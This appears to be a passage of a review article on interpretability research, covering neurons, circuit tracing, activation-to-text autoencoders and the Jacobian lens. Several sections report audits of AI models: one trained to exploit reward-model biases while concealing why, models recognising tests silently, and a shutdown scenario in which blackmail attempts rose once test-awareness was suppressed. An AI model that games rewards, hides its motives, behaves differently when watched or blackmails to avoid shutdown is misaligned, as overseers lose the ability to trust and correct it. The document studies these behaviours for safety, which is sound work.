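The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and skips the others. In every layer, the researchers kept the most active 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the intact model's loss were 2.0, the Chinchilla curve would equate this increase with cutting training compute to about a third. The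 damage is not negligible, but the autoencoders of 2024 did more at a single layer.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

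The 95% is the least impressive of these results because it is easy to tell passages about Colorado from random ones, and a judge with the vaguer description "American states" might do nearly as well. Writing a passage that sets a new activation record for a neuron is harder with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and one neuron for Colorado also has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

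Their sparsity figures all came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test removed neurons from each model until its loss had risen by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
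|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. AI agents read faster, but someone still has to turn that many descriptions into an account of what the model did. inneratom-ai points out that Goodfire's 7.8% excludes an expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, although a more efficient choice would need only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them.

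A further objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and wants to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt. If descriptions fit neurons well on ordinary web pages but badly on jailbreaks, they will fail on the inputs that a safety examiner most needs to understand.

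### A second look from Anthropic's blog

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, defended neurons with a different kind of evidence. Earlier studies mostly examined which texts make a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap examined what the neuron does to the output when it fires. A neuron always adds the same vector to the running list, multiplied by its activation, so its effect is much more consistent than its causes. One neuron in a Llama model fires when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

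They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron that did one job on some prompts and an unrelated job on others would not count toward that 1%, but Cammarata would count two jobs. The 1% therefore can't confirm his 90%, although both results suggest that neurons are easier to read than researchers believed in 2023.

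Shone and Dunlap also addressed two older objections. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Some researchers had objected that models represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. The second objection, that models spread a single fact over many neurons, was largely correct, and it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

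### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, though he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were increasing fast. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

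The two percentages measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles in one open model whose main function someone can name. Hilton's is a judgement about everything inside the most advanced models, including how the parts work together. The label "Titanic" is almost useless for the estimates of failure rates that ARC wants.

Researchers could understand most of a network's neurons but very few of the connections between them. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in which the first could influence the second through the running list. If researchers had identified what 90% of the neurons do and what 100 million of these connections do, they would understand only about 0.008% of the connections. Hilton didn't arrive at his figure this way, and most of the connections are probably unimportant, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

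The running list itself makes the connections hard to read. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models store overlapping features in the running list, not in the neurons. Space is short in the list because it has far fewer entries than the model has neurons. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's evidence about neurons is compatible with a great deal of overlap in the list through which they pass information.

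The triangle of features shows why that is a problem. Suppose one neuron writes feature A into the running list and a later neuron reads feature B from it. The directions of A and B have a dot product of −0.5, so from the weights, the first neuron seems to suppress the second. But if the second neuron is always inactive when A is present, there is nothing to suppress. The connection then has no function and exists only because A and B have to share a small space.

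In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections like this one, which are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. They had already seen signs of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To examine them, they trained a one-layer language model and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could remove them and read the rest more like a program. For now, they can avoid many of them by looking at one prompt at a time, since a connection can affect an answer only if the features at both ends are active.

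## Case studies that trace how a model reached one answer

Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, diagrams how a model arrived at one token of one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. Each diagram covers only a tiny part of what the model can do.

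### How the method builds a graph

The researchers first train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a single activation. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input from the running list at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

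The imitation is far from perfect. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers replaced every feed-forward layer with their best transcoder and tested the modified model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but without much confidence. The two versions predicted the same next token about half the time.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore make some adjustments. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, they add an error term to fill the gap, so that every activation and the final answer match the original exactly. They also record how much weight each attention head gave to each token in the real model, and hold those proportions fixed. (They do the same for a rescaling step between layers.) The features then influence one another only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, which makes it possible to calculate what each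 one contributed to the next:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up all the routes by which s's output can reach t without passing through another feature. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 3, and its weight to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" is 0.4. The edge is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the Austin feature's other incoming edges add up to 0.8, its total input is 2.0, and the Texas feature supplied 60% of it. An edge therefore measures one feature's direct contribution to another on this prompt, in the adjusted copy of the model. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out what would happen in the real model without the Texas feature.

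Together, the edges form an attribution graph, and even a short prompt can have millions of them. To find the ones that matter, the researchers ignore the edges' signs and convert each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is:

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. If the Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to the Austin feature, and the Austin feature supplies half of the input to the answer, this path counts for 30%. Removing the nodes with the least influence on the answer typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

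### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or might work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin".

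Because the graph describes an adjusted copy of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They chose their labels and groups before measuring anything. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

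The Texas features could still have been a by-product, if the word "Dallas" activated them and separately led to "Austin". To test this, the researchers traced the same question about Oakland and found the corresponding features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce. The prompt still mentioned Dallas and contained nothing about California, so the model must have used the state features to choose the capital.

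The graph also contains edges that run directly from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Swapping out the Texas features therefore doesn't show that Haiku always reaches "Austin" through Texas, and it can't show how much each route contributes when nobody interferes. The researchers also usually try an intervention at several depths in the model and use the one with the largest effect, which somewhat inflates the reported effects. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly those that replaced Texas with a place that is not a US state.

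### A planned rhyme and an unusual way to add

In another case, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green". They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. The intervention worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the model prepares the rhyme at that point.

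Haiku also adds 36 and 59 in a surprising way. One group of features estimates the rough size of the sum, at around 92. A separate group determines that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. But when someone asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do sums by a different process. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can therefore be false even without any deception.

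Experiments mostly supported this picture. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can find that year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

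With addition, the researchers also had a rare chance to check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Based on ordinary text, they first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 meant that the sum ends in 5. That label was wrong, because 7 plus 8 also ends in 5 but doesn't activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such mistakes must be when labeling dozens of subtly different refusal features, where nobody can list every case.

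### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at three hours per graph, tracing every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

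Holding attention fixed hides some of the most important steps. The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why. In the Dursley example, an attribution graph would show that "urs" came from the earlier "urs", but not how the induction head found it. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem with a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, and concede that it could count as a step backwards from what researchers understood in 2021. They also gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because B was the correct option, but not how it identified B as correct.

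Error terms can leave just as big a gap. Ameisen and colleagues tried a jailbreak that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This was probably because the prompt was so unlike the text their transcoder was trained on.

A graph also shows only active features, so it omits inactive ones that may matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and a familiar name switches them off. If the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, it may invent an answer because these features are inactive when they should be active. The researchers discovered this only by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin.

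One convincing case can refute a general claim, such as that language models never plan beyond the next word, but it can't show how common a mechanism is. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised the others or the transcoder lacked the right features. The "about a quarter" figure counts how often the researchers felt they had learned something. They had no ground truth to check against, so it could include graphs that were persuasive but wrong, and it isn't comparable to the accuracy of a prostate scan. To measure accuracy, someone would have to choose the prompts in advance, trace all of them, write down what each graph predicts, and report every failure.

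Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs generally predict the results of experiments. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with what happened to the second feature when they switched off the first in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. But when they made the same change in the adjusted copy and in the real model, the results were similar one layer later and grew much further apart over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that their method would quite probably miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing wrong should change anyone's mind only slightly.

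### Open tools, neurons and automatic labels

Outside researchers could soon try the method themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights, and by August researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other groups had published replications and extensions, with commentary by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) made some progress on attention by explaining attention patterns in terms of the features that interact to produce them, and added this information to the graphs. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, began offering graphs with interpretable attention from the OpenMOSS group and demonstrated them on the Dallas prompt.

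Researchers can also trace a model's answer without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research lab Transluce and Stanford, used the model's own neurons as the nodes of the graph, so they needed no error terms to correct for an imperfect substitute. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". When the researchers fixed all but about 200 of the feed-forward neurons at their average activations, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before.

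They then traced the Dallas question in a chat version of the same model and found 257 influential neurons. They hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had described in Haiku. Changing the strength of five groups changed the model's top answer as expected. Changing the sixth, for the concept of a state, did not, so its role remains unconfirmed. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, and someone who already knows which groups to look for has a good chance of finding them among 257 candidates.

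Arora and colleagues varied the strength of a single neuron that promotes naming a capital, and on most of the 50 questions in their set they could make the model give the state instead. This result is more convincing because they report the whole set, so readers can see how often the finding holds. Researchers have now found support for the Dallas circuit in different models and with different methods, but repeating one famous example doesn't show how many other questions would give such a clear result.

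The work of labelling is easier to reduce. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces a circuit, groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and has language models describe each group. The researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. The automatic descriptions did about as well as a human expert's at predicting which text activates a group (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and better at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). On the Dallas question, though, switching off most groups had little effect on the answer.

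The system was more useful for studying a jailbreak in which a hurried user asks about five leftover pills and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of trials. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, so the label seems apt. Another group was labelled "medication safety deflection", which also sounds like a safeguard, but the model gave no harmful advice when that group was switched off. An auditor who trusted the label without running the experiment would have misjudged the group's effect.

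*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of transcoder graphs and uses the results to search for interesting circuits without choosing a topic first. Its tests cover one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping method does not use a feature's position or the flow of influence between features. If automatic labels become reliable, researchers could trace thousands of prompts and report on all of them, which would remove much of the current bias towards reporting successes. They would still need to check the labels with experiments.

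### Models trained to be easier to trace

OpenAI has tried training models to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

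The circuit for closing a string with the matching single or double quotation mark is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. This account includes the attention step that Anthropic's original graphs left out. The parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

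Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 20 tokens have the same average as one in 10, so a long nested list can produce the same signal as a short flat one. The full model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to predict errors on new inputs, which is a much harder test than explaining an answer the model has already given.

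Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think the approach is unlikely to produce a frontier model. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day of work on each of the three circuits they studied closely. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a problem in November 2026. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

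Gao and colleagues hope to build fully interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3 and to learn from them what to look for in bigger ones. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in their only other test of the bridges so far, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest building such a sparse companion for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, in a frontier model.

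## Experiments that translate a model's activations into words

Circuit tracing produces features that someone still has to label and interpret. Other methods turn an activation directly into words, which anyone can read in seconds. This readability appeals to people who test models before release, but it also makes a wrong result easy to believe.

### Word lists and answers to questions

The oldest of these methods, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's final table of output weights to the running list at an earlier layer and shows the highest-scoring tokens. This works only if the earlier layer uses the same directions as the last one, which is roughly true late in the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question by getting from Mars to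 the colour red. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations together with a question and answers in ordinary sentences, so it can express more than a list of tokens. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles to answer questions about activations, classify them and predict the surrounding text. In their demonstration, another model had learned to play Taboo, where it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle named the model's goal and the secret word.

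An oracle may answer correctly without having found anything the model had worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If it reports that a model recognised a fraud, it may have recognised the fraud itself from the reconstructed text, whether or not the model had.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

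An examiner using an oracle also has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewording could shift the scores of the oracles trained for that study by 10%. The paper's main method, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor known answers.

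It uses three copies of one model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives one of its activations in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the researchers score the pair like this:

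score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0.

A description can score well under this formula without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the score rose while the text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the summaries, following instructions to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models.

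To find out whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training in all three models, though some gains were small. On one text classification test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. A model that just read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the descriptions improved, but not that they reveal anything hidden.

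In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set a harder test, using facts that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reports poorly, such as the period in which someone wrote a book or the native language of an essay's author. They asked the model for these facts in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its activations from reading that text. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. This is good evidence that an autoencoder can bring out information that a model has but doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the test has less room to reveal unreported information in a stronger model.

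### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions named that language long before the reply began.

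The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the most convincing case in the paper because the bad data can be verified without trusting the descriptions.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation is plausible, but the graph doesn't test it.

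They also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change. For the couplet about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common, though this behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

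Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited activation influences the model's choice. But they argue that the edit may work like a new instruction in the prompt, which would change the answer even if the original description of the activation was wrong. The edit therefore doesn't establish that the activation was a belief about rewards.

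### Unspoken awareness of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without writing so. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

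To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each. A grader model then checked the descriptions for references to a test, and a response was flagged if any of its descriptions contained one. When two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, they agreed with the grader on 97%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged 16% of responses in a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. The rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

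These percentages don't measure how many tests the model recognized as tests. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a positive rate of 0.35% per description would flag 16% of responses. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions.

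They had no ground truth for what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, though several differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

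Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represents artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. Steering is the hardest result to explain this way, because the researchers derived the steering direction from prompts that differed in whether they announced a test. But the activation might still represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present situation. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

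### A model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method in an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. The model exploited 47 of the reward models' supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed the reason. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Without access to the training data, the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools, including sparse autoencoders.

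In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, and the descriptions attributed the chocolate in it to "known reward model biases". This is an advance in discovery, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An examiner looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

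### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for the way directions change between layers. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the running list affects the final list, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to obtain a table J. The lens then works in two steps:

estimated final list = J × running list at this layer

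token scores = output weights × rescaled estimate

Suppose the list has two entries, and in the final layer the first favours "red" and the second favours "Mars". The logit lens would read a middle-layer list of (2, 1) as "red". But suppose that, on average, each unit of the first entry adds 3 to the second entry of the final list, and each unit of the second adds 1 to the first, with no other effects. The estimated final list is then (1, 6), which the Jacobian lens reads as "Mars".

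The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Computing it takes one multiplication by J per layer plus the model's normal last step, whereas an autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a refinement, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and combines the tables using learned weights. The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The result is still one table per layer. According to the announcement, which gives no figures, the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

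### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and that most of its processing doesn't use them. They call this set the J-space. At a typical token it contains about 25 active directions, each linked to one vocabulary token, and these account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain shares a small part of its contents with many specialised processes.

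In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

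Some influence on the model's reports is built into the method, because the lens looks for directions that affect what the model says. The results on reasoning are more surprising. The model must identify a spider before it can say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

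If the J-space is a workspace, many different computations should be able to use the same entry. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question, however, similar swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

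Some tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token nearly eliminated two-step reasoning, but barely affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions or its judgements of sentiment.

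*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings do not settle that question.

In a blackmail test, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and similar directions, the share of responses that openly mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. This is worrying because the model's perfect record had depended partly on recognising the test.

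Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. It lists single tokens without showing how they relate, so a reader has to guess whether "prompt" and "injection" belong together. A model might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, as it does when it continues a Spanish passage.

### When a fluent description is wrong

An autoencoder's full sentences are easier to read than a list of tokens, but many of the sentences are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model answered questions about a text using only the autoencoder's description of it. Another split each description into claims and checked them against the text.

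| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description called him Kristopher Ellis, among other names. But an unsupported claim can be true. A correct report that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention a rabbit. The last column therefore measures how far descriptions go beyond the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about a model's reasoning.

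Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims in the descriptions for Opus 4.6. The descriptions were more reliable about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. These rules are sensible, but the researchers could test them only on claims about the text.

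Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make descriptions more truthful. The share of false claims stayed about the same while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. A false detail can help the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names a king the text never mentions still points to roughly the right activation.

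Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Describing it as horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward such partial information, and unsupported claims then increased more slowly.

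In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that he knew the activation contained. Even so, a good reconstruction score mostly reflects the gist of a description.

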